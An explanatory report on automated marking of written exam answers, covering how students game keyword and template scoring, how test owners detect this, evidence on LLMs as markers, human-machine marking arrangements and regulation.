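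The exam board could easily miss this. If it rechecks the program on the old answers, it will get 93% every time. The proportion of candidates earning the mark rises from 64% to 80%, which looks like better teaching. To find the problem, the board needs experts to mark a sample of the new answers without scanning for the terms.

The rise from 40 to 200 is invented. The number of real candidates who would change their answers presumably depends on how easily they can find out what earns marks and how much they have to gain.

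### Students who guessed what the computer wanted

Open University students had little to gain from gaming their practice questions, but some still adjusted their answers to suit a computer. Jordan (2009), in *Assessment for learning*, describes six volunteers who thought aloud while they worked. Nobody told them at first how the software marked their answers. One of them, whom Jordan calls Philip, wondered aloud how little he could enter, typed a single word and got the mark.

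Five of the six wrote phrases instead of sentences. They may have assumed that the program only looked for keywords, but the question appeared above the answer box, so they may just have seen no point in repeating it. Other students' answers show clearer signs of being written for a computer. One wrote "fragmental. permeable. porous", which Jordan interprets as an attempt to help the computer. That student may have understood the rocks well but reduced a good answer to a list because they believed computers look for keywords, leaving a careful marker with less evidence of understanding.

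Other students added words when an answer was marked wrong. The system allowed three attempts at each question, and one student changed "small grain size and no crystals" to "small grain size and no crystals sand cement" on a later try. This is closer to gaming, though a student told that an answer is wrong might also think something is missing from it.

Observers can also suspect gaming where there is none. The sixth volunteer, Colin, wrote such long answers that the researchers first thought he was packing in keywords. But he reworded and punctuated them carefully, and he had said at the start that he would answer as he did for a human tutor.

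People also suspect students of contradicting themselves on purpose, in the hope that one half of the answer earns the mark. *E-assessment for learning?* (Jordan and Mitchell, 2009) gives "It has direction. It does not have direction" as an example of what people imagine students write. A real student, asked what velocity tells you that speed does not, instead wrote "direction and acceleration". The software matched "direction" and gave the mark, but the tutors and the question's author refused it because "acceleration" showed that the student had misunderstood.

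When an answer contained the right keywords but the software couldn't parse the sentence, the software flagged it as close to a model answer. The university initially gave such answers the benefit of the doubt. Students could have exploited this leniency, since a bare list of keywords might well have qualified. It also made the marks less accurate on two of the seven questions in the marking trial. Jordan and Mitchell attribute this to answers with the right words in the wrong order, such as "gravitational energy is converted to kinetic energy" when the reverse was correct. The university then kept the leniency only for questions where it was known not to cause this problem.

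### Word lists on Edgenuity

In 2020, American school pupils found a much bigger weakness in Edgenuity, an online learning platform used by more than 20,000 schools. Dana Simmons, a history professor at the University of California, found her son in tears over a mark of 50 out of 100 for his first history homework, according to The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*. The mark had arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* reports that she studied the correct answers, which the platform revealed afterwards, and concluded that a program was scanning for keywords.

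From then on, her 12-year-old son wrote two sentences followed by a list of relevant words, and he began to get full marks. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* quotes his list for a question about the advantages of Constantinople's location: "Wealth, caravan, ship, India, China, Middle East".

Edgenuity did not respond to repeated requests for comment from The Verge, which first reported the story, according to Slashdot's *These Students Figured Out Their Tests Were Graded by AI* (2020). But the company's help pages described the scoring rule. On some questions, an answer with none of the keywords got 0% and an answer with at least one got 100%. On others, Fox Business adds, the score depended on how many keywords the answer contained. So the evidence that the platform matched keywords comes from the company as well as from Simmons's investigation.

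Under the one-keyword rule, pupils didn't even need to write the two sentences. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system* reports that some got a perfect score by copying the question into the answer box, presumably because questions often contain the keywords.

We know much less about how many pupils did this. The news reports all draw on The Verge's account of one family and a few other students. One of those students used keywords when "completely clueless" and found that it usually worked. Short answers were only a small part of pupils' work on the platform. Teachers could also review and change the marks. Students said this didn't seem to happen, but they may not have known.

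Simmons said her son had gone from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing". That may be a little harsh, because he usually picked the keywords from the article or video the question was about, which takes some idea of what is relevant. But it takes far less understanding than explaining why Constantinople's position made the Byzantine Empire powerful.

She also pointed out that he had the advantage of highly educated parents who were interested in technology. Two pupils who know the same amount of Byzantine history could get an F and an A+ because only one of them knows about the word lists. Gaming therefore changes how candidates rank as well as raising the average score.

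### Memorised templates in English tests

Candidates have much more to gain from tests that help to decide university places and visas. One such test is PTE Academic, an English test owned by the education company Pearson and marked mainly by computer. Some candidates memorise templates, which are ready-made answers with gaps for the topic. One essay template begins "In this burgeoning epoch of science and technology" and has its first gap soon after.

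*Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, a Pearson paper by Hughes and Clesham (2024), says that memorised answers are by far the most common form of gaming attempted on the test. In one speaking task, candidates have 40 seconds to describe a picture. A template for this task has them list colours and numbers they can see, and some decide which colours to mention before they have seen the picture.

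A bare list of keywords has relevant words but no sentences, so a marker that requires good grammar will reject it. The same marker may still reward a template, which has fluent sentences with almost nothing relevant in them.

*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a program Pearson built to detect templates. The program compares short runs of words in an essay with known templates and with the question, allowing for small differences. It then counts the words that match neither, which are probably the candidate's own. It was tested on 106 essays, 55 of which human experts had labelled as heavily templated. It flagged 32 of those 55, missing 42%, and flagged none of the other 51.

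A cautious threshold makes sense because, from 2022, Pearson's scoring system automatically gave zero to answers that its detectors flagged. To check the essay detector, two people independently judged 2,000 essays. They agreed on 1,530, and among these the detector flagged 16 that both had passed. Pearson reviewed the 16, found a good deal of known template text in every one and decided that the detector had flagged them correctly. That may well be true, since no rater knows every template, but Pearson was judging its own program, and the calculation left out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, which were presumably the hardest to judge.

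Templates can fool people too. Samant and colleagues report that raters who meet a template for the first time often give the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and recognise it only after seeing nearly the same words several times. When Pearson had 4,000 essays labelled twice, the two labels matched 77% of the time, with a kappa of only .45. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a template, since phrases like "in conclusion" are normal in essays, and some candidates start from a template but write plenty of their own.

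Soon after Pearson released its first template detector, the proportion of essays it flagged began to fall. Staff looked at recent essays and social media and found that candidates had switched to new templates rather than abandoning them. People online were saying that the "algorithm had changed". The detection rate jumped with each new version of the detector, then declined again. This is good evidence that candidates adapt to a scoring system, and quickly enough for its owner to notice within months. Pearson removed the dates and percentages from its published graph, so outsiders can't tell how many candidates were involved.

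Pearson looks for new templates by searching the web and by comparing candidates' answers with one another. TOEFL Resources' *More on templates and human raters*, a post on a test-preparation blog, points out that some students pay experts for templates that nobody else will use. Neither search is likely to find those.

ETS, which owns the rival TOEFL test, has a system for catching candidates who recite prepared answers in the speaking section. *AutoSSD* (Fauss, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system transcribes recordings and compares every answer with every other answer. For tasks based on a reading passage or a lecture, it also compares each answer with the task's own text. Human experts review the pairs that look suspiciously similar. The table shows how often a review led ETS to cancel some or all of a candidate's scores between November 2022 and March 2023.

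| What the system compared | Flagged pairs that led to a cancellation |
|---|---|
| Two answers to a question about the candidate's own opinions or experience | 29% |
| Two answers to a task based on reading or listening | 48% |
| An answer and the text of the task | 64% |

These figures are lower than the 100% for Pearson's essay detector, but ETS sets its thresholds low on purpose and aims for about half of its flags to be right. A person checks every flag, so a false alarm takes some staff time but doesn't affect the candidate's score. Nobody reviewed the pairs that the system didn't flag, so Fauss and colleagues can't say how much cheating it missed. They expect to keep adjusting the thresholds because test takers adapt to systems like this one.

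### What the test owners changed in 2025 and 2026

Pearson responded to templates by adding human markers, who under its 2024 plan would mark the content of answers to two speaking tasks alongside the software. In a trial with 998 people, speaking scores under the new arrangement correlated at .95 with scores from the automated system alone. This suggests the change makes little difference to honest candidates. But people in a trial have less reason to recite templates, so the result is weak evidence of how well human markers deal with templates.

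Pearson (2025) then announced further changes from 7 August 2025, including two new speaking tasks and more use of human experts to detect copied or unoriginal answers. According to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*, a person and the software now both mark content on seven of the 22 question types, including the essay. If they disagree, a second person decides. One of the new tasks asks candidates to respond to an everyday situation, and Pearson's *Mastering PTE Academic* tells them to use their own ideas and language.

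Pearson's *PTE Academic Score Guide* (2024) already said that an answer would get no marks if so much of it was memorised that it didn't deal properly with the question. A zero can greatly lower a candidate's score, because Pearson's *Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners* gives the essay about 31% of the writing score and the picture description about 31% of the speaking score.

TOEFL changed in January 2026. *The New TOEFL iBT 2026*, a guide from the language school MLI, describes a new interview task in which candidates hear each question and answer without preparation time. This gives them less chance to fit a template to the question, though the guide doesn't give this as ETS's reason for introducing the task.

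ETS seems to rely less on human markers than Pearson now does. ETS's *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT Enhancements* says that its AI engine will score the speaking and writing answers. Sabancı University's *2026 TOEFL iBT*, an account of an ETS event, reports that some answers may not reach a human rater. If templates work better against software than against people, candidates now have more reason to try them on TOEFL than on PTE. But Pearson's raters were often unsure what counted as a template, so human marking may not deter candidates much unless the raters also see what the detector found.

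### Estimating the risk before candidates find out

Researchers call these tactics construct-irrelevant response strategies, meaning ways of answering that avoid or disguise the skill being tested. In *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)*, Bejar, Flor and colleagues (2014) imitated one by putting longer, rarer synonyms into real GRE essays. Most of the e-rater scores did not change.

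*Managing What We Can Measure* (Higgins and Heilman, 2014) proposes a general framework for assessing the risk of gaming before a marker goes into use, and gives a first demonstration of it in an experiment on short-answer systems from a public competition. A later ETS patent, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019), turns the idea into a routine series of altered-answer tests. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) examines gaming on medical questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis, where a candidate might list several diagnoses and hope that one matches.

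The damage a weakness does still depends on how many candidates exploit it. In the 1,000-answer example, a tester could add the terms to all 330 answers that lacked both the terms and the understanding, and the keyword marker would credit every one. In the real exam, if 160 of those 330 candidates add the terms, 25% of the credited answers lack understanding, compared with about 9% if 16 candidates do so.

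A developer can measure a marking system's weakness before launch, but can't count how many candidates exploit it until afterwards. It seems safest to assume that candidates will find any trick that is easy and works well, since the Simmons family needed only a few days to find one. A trick that takes weeks of practice and gains half a mark is less worrying, because candidates might do better to spend that time learning the subject.

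### What happens to teaching

Testing specialists call a test's effect on teaching and learning washback. The clearest evidence comes from coaching for English tests. Hughes and Clesham quote a 2020 study of people who had taken PTE more than once. In it, Knoch and colleagues found that Australia's strict language requirements for permanent residency encouraged learners to adopt any strategy they thought effective, whether or not it improved their English.

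Some of that coaching rests on false ideas about the software. Coaches have told candidates to imitate a British accent, to speak like a robot, or to repeat only part of a sentence when the task is to repeat it all. Candidates who follow this advice waste preparation time even if it has no effect on their scores. An automated marker can therefore distort learning even when it doesn't reward the wrong things, if enough people believe it does.

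Coaching advice can also improve when the scoring changes. Since Pearson began to detect templates, Samant and colleagues have seen more online videos warning that a template alone won't earn a high score. The videos tell candidates to write about the actual question, fill the template's gaps with more than single words and get the grammar right. This evidence is encouraging, but it comes from the company's own monitoring and includes no count of the videos. Candidates who follow the advice are also still using templates.

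There is less evidence about ordinary schools. Jordan cites Murphy, who reported in 2008 that actual writing can begin to disappear from the curriculum where important writing tests are multiple-choice. She also cites Snyder, who described in 1971 how students follow a "hidden curriculum" set by the hurdles they expect to face. Both support the idea that teaching and study follow the test, but neither is about marking by keywords.

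Keyword-led marking plausibly has a similar effect, whether a person or a machine does it. A physics teacher who reads "1 mark: balanced forces" in an old mark scheme has good reason to make the class memorise the phrase, because an examiner or program scanning for it will give the mark. That might leave less time for problems like the one about the lift. But pupils need to learn the phrase anyway, and a good teacher can use the mark scheme to start a discussion of what "balanced" means.

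An experiment could show which happens more often. Researchers could give some teachers a mark scheme that lists terms and others one that accepts correct physics in any wording, then set both groups' pupils the hailstone question and an unfamiliar problem. If the classes did equally well on the hailstone question but those taught with the list did worse on the unfamiliar problem, the list would have harmed the teaching.

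Replacing the marker might not help much, though. In a 2013 article quoted by Hughes and Clesham, Green argues that high stakes drive teachers and learners to memorise, and that the test's format may make relatively little difference. In support, Hughes and Clesham say that candidates can find essay templates online for every high-stakes English test. But the newer PTE videos suggest that scoring can still affect what candidates practise. Practising how to answer the question is a better use of their time than memorising a template paragraph.

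## Deciding which uses the evidence supports

After an exam board has altered some answers, interviewed some candidates and watched for memorised phrases, it still has to decide what the marks can be used for. Michael Kane, an American testing theorist, proposed setting out the reasoning step by step, from a candidate's answer to a decision about the candidate. Each step needs its own evidence, and strong evidence for one step can't make up for weak evidence for another.

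| Step | What it assumes | How rewarding words can break it |
|---|---|---|
| From answer to score | The hailstone mark goes to answers that get the physics right | "Not balanced" earns the mark and "cancel out" doesn't |
| From score to similar tasks | Someone who does well on this paper would do well on another like it | It may not, because the same vocabulary helps on both papers |
| From similar tasks to wider understanding | Someone who does well can also work out the forces on a lift | The candidate knows the phrase but can't use the idea |
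| From understanding to decision | Candidates who pass are ready for the next course | Unready candidates pass, and some ready ones fail |

Candidates who gain marks through vocabulary will probably gain them again on the next paper, so their scores will be consistent. A board that checks only for consistency could therefore conclude that keyword marking works very well.

The mark scheme partly determines where the inference from a candidate's answer to their understanding fails. If the scheme requires a statement that the forces balance, software that credits "not balanced" has given the wrong score. If the scheme says only "1 mark: balanced forces", a marker who credits a bare list of keywords containing that phrase has arguably followed it. The mistake comes later, when somebody treats that mark as a sign that the candidate understands forces. Better software can correct scores that depart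 from the scheme, but it can't make up for a scheme that asks for too little.

More modest claims, such as that a pupil remembers the word "melting", need less evidence. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) does not cover tasks that fixed rules can mark with certainty, such as a question with a single correct word. For other tasks, it says there is generally no single acceptable accuracy threshold, because the right one depends on what the test measures, how people use the scores and what harm a wrong decision could do. It also asks test owners to consider how a scoring method affects the whole test, including whether it changes what the test measures.

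### What to ask for when an LLM does the marking

Casabianca and colleagues list the evidence a test owner should collect for each kind of marker. They group it under the headings of the *Standards*, but most of the evidence they list for generative AI also fits Kane's chain.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| From answer to score | Reasons for choosing the model; a record of the prompt, examples and any fine-tuning; agreement with good human marks; expert review of answers at every score level and of unusual answers; expert review of the model's stated reasons; repeated marking of the same answers over time |
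| From score to similar tasks | Correlations between questions; the effect of the model's inconsistency on the reliability of the final score |
| From similar tasks to wider understanding | Correlations with other tests and outside measures |
| From understanding to decision | Studies of intended and unintended consequences; checks for unfairness to particular groups |

Expert review of answers at every score level is the check most likely to expose keyword matching. An expert who checks whether each answer that got the mark states the physics will find those that didn't deserve it. Reading the answers that got nothing will also reveal those that were wrongly denied credit.

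Casabianca and colleagues filled in their own list for an early version of GPT-4, which marked essays from the GRE, the TOEFL and Praxis Core, a test for people entering teacher training. On all three tests, GPT-4 agreed with human raters less well than the older e-rater engine did. The QWK was .76 for GPT-4 against .88 for e-rater on the GRE, .67 against .84 on Praxis and .55 against .60 on the TOEFL.

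The gaps in the list are more instructive than those figures, since GPT-4 is now obsolete. Nobody had marked the essays again later to see whether the scores held. The sample was too small to compare groups of candidates, and there were no outside measures. The prompt included an instruction to give zero to any answer that would frustrate a high-school English teacher, but nobody tested whether GPT-4 followed it. Subject experts judged the model's reasons accurate for 65% of the answers they reviewed. Casabianca and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to support using GPT-4's scores in these tests, except in combination with e-rater or human scores.

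A current model might well agree better with the human raters, but the other gaps would remain until someone did the work of closing them. Casabianca and colleagues warn that this work is slow and expensive, so an off-the-shelf LLM may save less money than its buyers expect.

### Five ways to use a machine

The same software can be acceptable in one role and not in another, because the arrangement determines which of its errors reach the candidate.

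| Arrangement | Errors that remain | What a candidate could reasonably appeal against |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | All the machine's errors | The machine's mark, if a person will re-mark the answer |
| Machine as one of two markers | Errors that both markers make, and part of the others if the board averages the marks | The final mark, or the rule for combining the two |
| Machine as a check on a person | Human errors that the machine shares or overlooks | The examiner's mark, as in ordinary marking |
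| Machine, with doubtful answers sent to people | Errors that the machine makes with high confidence | The mark, or the decision not to send the answer to a person |
| Practice feedback only | Wrong advice that nobody corrects | Usually nothing, though a pupil can ask the teacher |

Appeals do little to correct the errors caused by keyword matching. A candidate who wrote "cancel out" and got no marks has a reason to complain, but nobody appeals against credit they didn't earn. A low rate of successful appeals is therefore not evidence that false credit is rare. An appeal is also useless if the same program marks the answer again, because a fixed program will repeat its mistake and an LLM may change the mark at random.

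Even a human review has limits. Reviewers of GCSE and A-level marking in England change a mark only if they find an error, not because they would have been slightly more generous. The complaints body for universities in England and Wales can't overrule academic judgement. But a university may struggle to rely on that limit if no academic judged the essay. Students seem likely to challenge this, since they tend to be "vehemently opposed" to academics using AI in marking, according to Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026).

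Averaging two sets of marks cancels some of the random error in each. In the GPT-4 trial, two human raters' scores for 123 TOEFL essays correlated at .70, while the average of GPT-4's and e-rater's scores correlated with the second rater's at .84. The machines' average therefore matched the second rater's scores more closely than the first rater's scores did. But Casabianca and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that the scores agree for the right reasons, and averaging can't remove a preference that both machines share, such as one for long essays. Averaging can also reduce agreement. On Praxis, the two raters' scores correlated at .94, and mixing GPT-4's scores into the first rater's lowered the correlation to .82.

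On a one-mark question, the board would do better to send disagreements to a senior examiner. Suppose a hurried examiner wrongly credits 10 in every 100 answers that say "not balanced", and the machine wrongly credits 30. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will credit about 3, and the senior examiner will catch the rest. If the same answers fool both markers, as many as 10 will get through. A machine trained on hurried examiners' marks is a poor second marker because it is likely to make the same mistakes.

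A machine can be used to check a human examiner's marking. The examiner's mark stands unless the machine's is very different, in which case another person looks at the work. The machine's mistakes only waste time, provided that examiners don't see its mark before deciding on theirs. The University of Cambridge suggests this use for the models it tested on psychology essays, which it found unfit to set marks. The models matched the official degree class for 63% of the Cambridge essays, 53% of Nottingham's and 35% of Manchester Metropolitan's.

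An exam board can use automated marking and send doubtful answers to people, as Texas does. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* praises a project that did this, in which AI agreed with moderated marks on more than 91% of tens of thousands of answers. The association, which promotes technology in assessment, gives no figures for the answers that were not referred. Those figures matter because a keyword marker can mismark "The forces on the hailstone are not balanced" without flagging it as doubtful. A board can find such errors only by also having people check a random sample of the answers that were not referred.

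Singapore's education ministry has built AI tools for practice feedback into the Student Learning Space, the online platform its schools share. One drafts feedback on short answers, and another picks out language errors in English writing, which leaves the teacher more time for the content. If the short-answer tool praises a pupil for saying "balanced", the teacher can correct it, and no certificate depends on it. But busy teachers may pass the drafts on unread. Copeland (2026), in *The risks of letting AI mark assessments and give feedback*, urges caution about feedback as well as grades.

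### AI marks for practice essays

In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (August 2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues tested whether students could use ChatGPT to estimate an essay's mark. They took 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words, each marked by one academic on seven criteria, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark them under four conditions. In two conditions, the models received only the criteria and marked the essays either separately or all in one long chat. In the other two, they also received some of the human marks, with or without the academics' feedback.

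Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) put the average result in its headline. The academics' marks averaged 66.1, and six of the eight combinations of AI model and condition averaged significantly higher, by up to 7.3 marks. One averaged about the same, and one averaged 3.6 marks lower.

The average hides a more serious problem, which is that the models give weaker and stronger essays nearly the same mark. An essay that an academic had given 50, a low second-class mark, would be expected to get about 66 or 67 from the models, and so would one that had got 80, a high first. Marks like these would be useless for a pass/fail decision, since nearly everyone would pass.

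Some of this may be due to how the academics marked. Kay and colleagues chose essays to cover a wide range of marks, and a few of the highest and lowest marks probably reflected the luck of getting a generous or harsh marker. A second academic would also have marked those essays closer to the middle. Kay and colleagues accept that a consensus of several markers would have been a better standard. But luck would have to account for nearly all the differences between the academics' marks to explain a result this extreme. The Cambridge team also found a milder version of the same pattern with newer models and moderated marks.

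These results don't show that the models matched keywords. The largest rise, 16 marks, was for the content of the essays when GPT-4o marked them in one chat. A model that rewards topic vocabulary would produce that result, but so would one that avoids low marks. The study used unaltered essays, so it can't show which explanation is right. Its evidence is also too narrow to support the claim in Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026) that generative AI can't replace human markers, because it covered one kind of essay and two models that OpenAI has since replaced.

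### A pass/fail science paper

Suppose a board sets a science paper for 2,000 people who want to train as laboratory technicians. The paper has 20 multiple-choice questions and 20 one-mark explanations, and the pass mark is 24 out of 40. The board wants software to mark the explanations.

It draws 400 scripts at random. Two experts mark every explanation slowly, without seeing the software's marks, and settle their disagreements.

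| | Software passes | Software fails |
|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 262 | 8 |
| Experts fail | 22 | 108 |

The software makes the right pass/fail decision 92.5% of the time, with a kappa of .82. But it passes 22 of the 130 candidates who should fail, or 17%. With so few scripts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 24%. When the experts reread those 22 scripts, they find that most of the extra marks came from answers with the right terms and the wrong physics. The failure is in the step from answer to score, and the errors accumulate for the same candidates instead of cancelling out.

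Before rejecting the software, the board has to find out how accurately its ordinary examiners would mark the same 400 scripts. Working at their normal speed, they get 18 decisions wrong, nine in each direction. If they had got 40 wrong, the board would have had no reason to prefer them on accuracy.

As a compromise, the board also considers having examiners re-mark only the scripts that the software scores within three marks of the pass mark. These 90 scripts include 15 of the software's 22 wrong passes and 7 of its 8 wrong fails, but examiners also make 16 of their 18 errors on them. Finally, the board tries having examiners mark everything, with a senior examiner settling each answer where their mark differs from the software's.

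| Arrangement | Wrong passes | Wrong fails | Answers that people mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| Software, with examiners near the pass mark | 15 | 9 | 1,800 |
| Examiners alone | 9 | 9 | 8,000 |
| Examiners, with the software as a check | 5 | 3 | 8,640 |

Re-marking only the scripts near the pass mark saves most of the work, but it misses 7 wrong passes. The software gave each of these candidates at least 28 marks when they deserved at most 23. These candidates gained the most from vocabulary, and there will be more of them if people learn that the software rewards it.

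For this paper, the evidence supports having examiners mark the answers and using the software as a check. Compared with using examiners alone, this adds 8% to the marking and cuts wrong decisions from 18 to 8, or about 50 fewer among all 2,000 candidates. A candidate who fails can appeal against an examiner's mark and have another person read the answer.

The board still doesn't know whether those who pass can do the work. To find out, it could check how some of them do in the training course, or replace a few familiar questions with ones like the lift problem. If it only wanted a practice paper, the software alone might be enough, as long as every candidate saw the model answers whatever their mark.

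### What regulators and test owners have done

Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, told exam boards in September 2023 that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules, partly because they require human judgement (Ofqual, 2024). Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that the rules define an assessor as a person, and that this also applies when a school or college does the marking. Ofqual also cited possible bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. It sees a role for AI in supporting human marking and checking its quality. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking* repeats that AI can't be the only means of deciding a mark.

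Ofqual updated its 2024 paper on 16 July 2026, with more emphasis on innovation and growth. Its approach "remains the same", according to the notice in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, so the ban on using AI as the sole marker appears to stand.

Ofqual's definition of AI is a poor guide to which automated markers reward keywords, which were not its stated concern. In its 2024 paper, Ofqual says that computer marking isn't AI if experts set the rules and the system can't go beyond them. Under that definition, a list that credits "balanced" wherever it occurs is not AI, but an LLM that distinguishes "balanced" from "not balanced" is. An exam board would still have to show that marks from such a list were valid.

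The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. It doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people, but it classes AI systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, even if the results only guide a student's learning. Using an automated marker only for practice therefore doesn't automatically exempt it. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep records, meet accuracy standards and make human oversight possible. People affected by certain important decisions can demand an explanation of the system's part in them, which would help a candidate who wants to appeal.

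The Act makes exceptions for some minor roles, such as a system that compares a teacher's grades with that teacher's usual pattern and flags anomalies afterwards. This is close to using a machine to check a person's marking. Most of the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for marking systems, so a board should check which date is now in force. The Act covers these systems because of their power over people's education, whether or not they rely on keywords.

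Australia came closest to deciding on the grounds discussed here. The authority that runs NAPLAN, the national literacy and numeracy tests, had planned to have software mark pupils' essays alongside human markers. Perelman repeated his case against such software in a 2017 report for a teachers' union. That December, education ministers rejected the plan, even with a person also marking every essay. The worry was more about software relying on proxies for good writing than about it matching lists of expected terms, and nothing had yet gone wrong with real pupils' marks. Teachers' distrust presumably mattered as well as the evidence.

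Texas, by contrast, kept its engine. Zeroes jumped there in December 2023, and some may have been false denials, but it isn't clear whether the engine caused the jump. Families and districts can pay to have an answer rescored, and they get the fee back if the score goes up. As with any appeal, this process can uncover only marks that were too low.

In Massachusetts, AI gave wrong scores to about 1,400 essays in the 2025 state tests. Over the summer, a teacher in Lowell who knew the pupils' work noticed that some scores didn't fit what they had written. The district told the state, and the testing contractor, Cognia, rescored the essays before the results became final. The public accounts describe a fault in the scoring process and don't mention keywords. People had given a second reading to only about a tenth of the essays, and this didn't catch the problem. Letting districts query preliminary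 results worked here, but a teacher is more likely to query a good essay with a low score than a weak one with a high score.

### Checking again when the model changes

All of the board's evidence about its science paper concerns one version of the software. After an update, the board can compare the old and new rules line by line if the software uses a keyword list, but it may know only that the version number has changed if the software uses another company's LLM.

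Kay and colleagues found that when the models marked each essay separately, GPT-4o's marks averaged 1.2 above the academics' and GPT-5.1's averaged 3.6 below. A university that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 and changed nothing else would have lowered its average by nearly five marks. Changing the procedure had an even larger effect. GPT-5.1's average rose by about 11 marks when it marked all the essays in one chat. A new prompt, a new set of examples or a new way of feeding in the scripts therefore needs checking as much as a new model does.

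Casabianca and colleagues recommend marking the same set of answers again in each scoring period. Because the answers are fixed, any change in the marks must come from the marker. They also advise replacing the set if the candidate population changes, since the old answers would no longer represent it. They think online services are a poor choice for a test that needs consistent scores over many years, because companies withdraw old models on their own schedule. An exam board has more control over a model it runs on its own computers, though Casabianca and colleagues would monitor that too.

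A model's marks can vary from run to run even when the model hasn't been updated. With temperature set to zero, a fine-tuned Llama model gave perfectly consistent scores in tests, but GPT-4 didn't. The board needs to know how much the old model's marks vary between runs before it can tell whether the new model marks differently.

Comparing averages isn't enough, because opposite changes can leave the average unchanged. If the new model stops crediting 25 answers that say "not balanced" and starts crediting 25 that say "cancel out", it is much better than the old one, and if it does the reverse, it is much worse. Somebody has to read the 50 answers whose marks changed to find out which happened.

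The fixed set should also include altered answers, since contradictions and bare lists of keywords are rare in ordinary scripts. Suppose "not" is inserted into 200 correct answers. If the old model gave none of them the mark and the new model gives it to 30, the board should keep using the old model until it knows why. If the old model is no longer available, people can mark those questions in the meantime.
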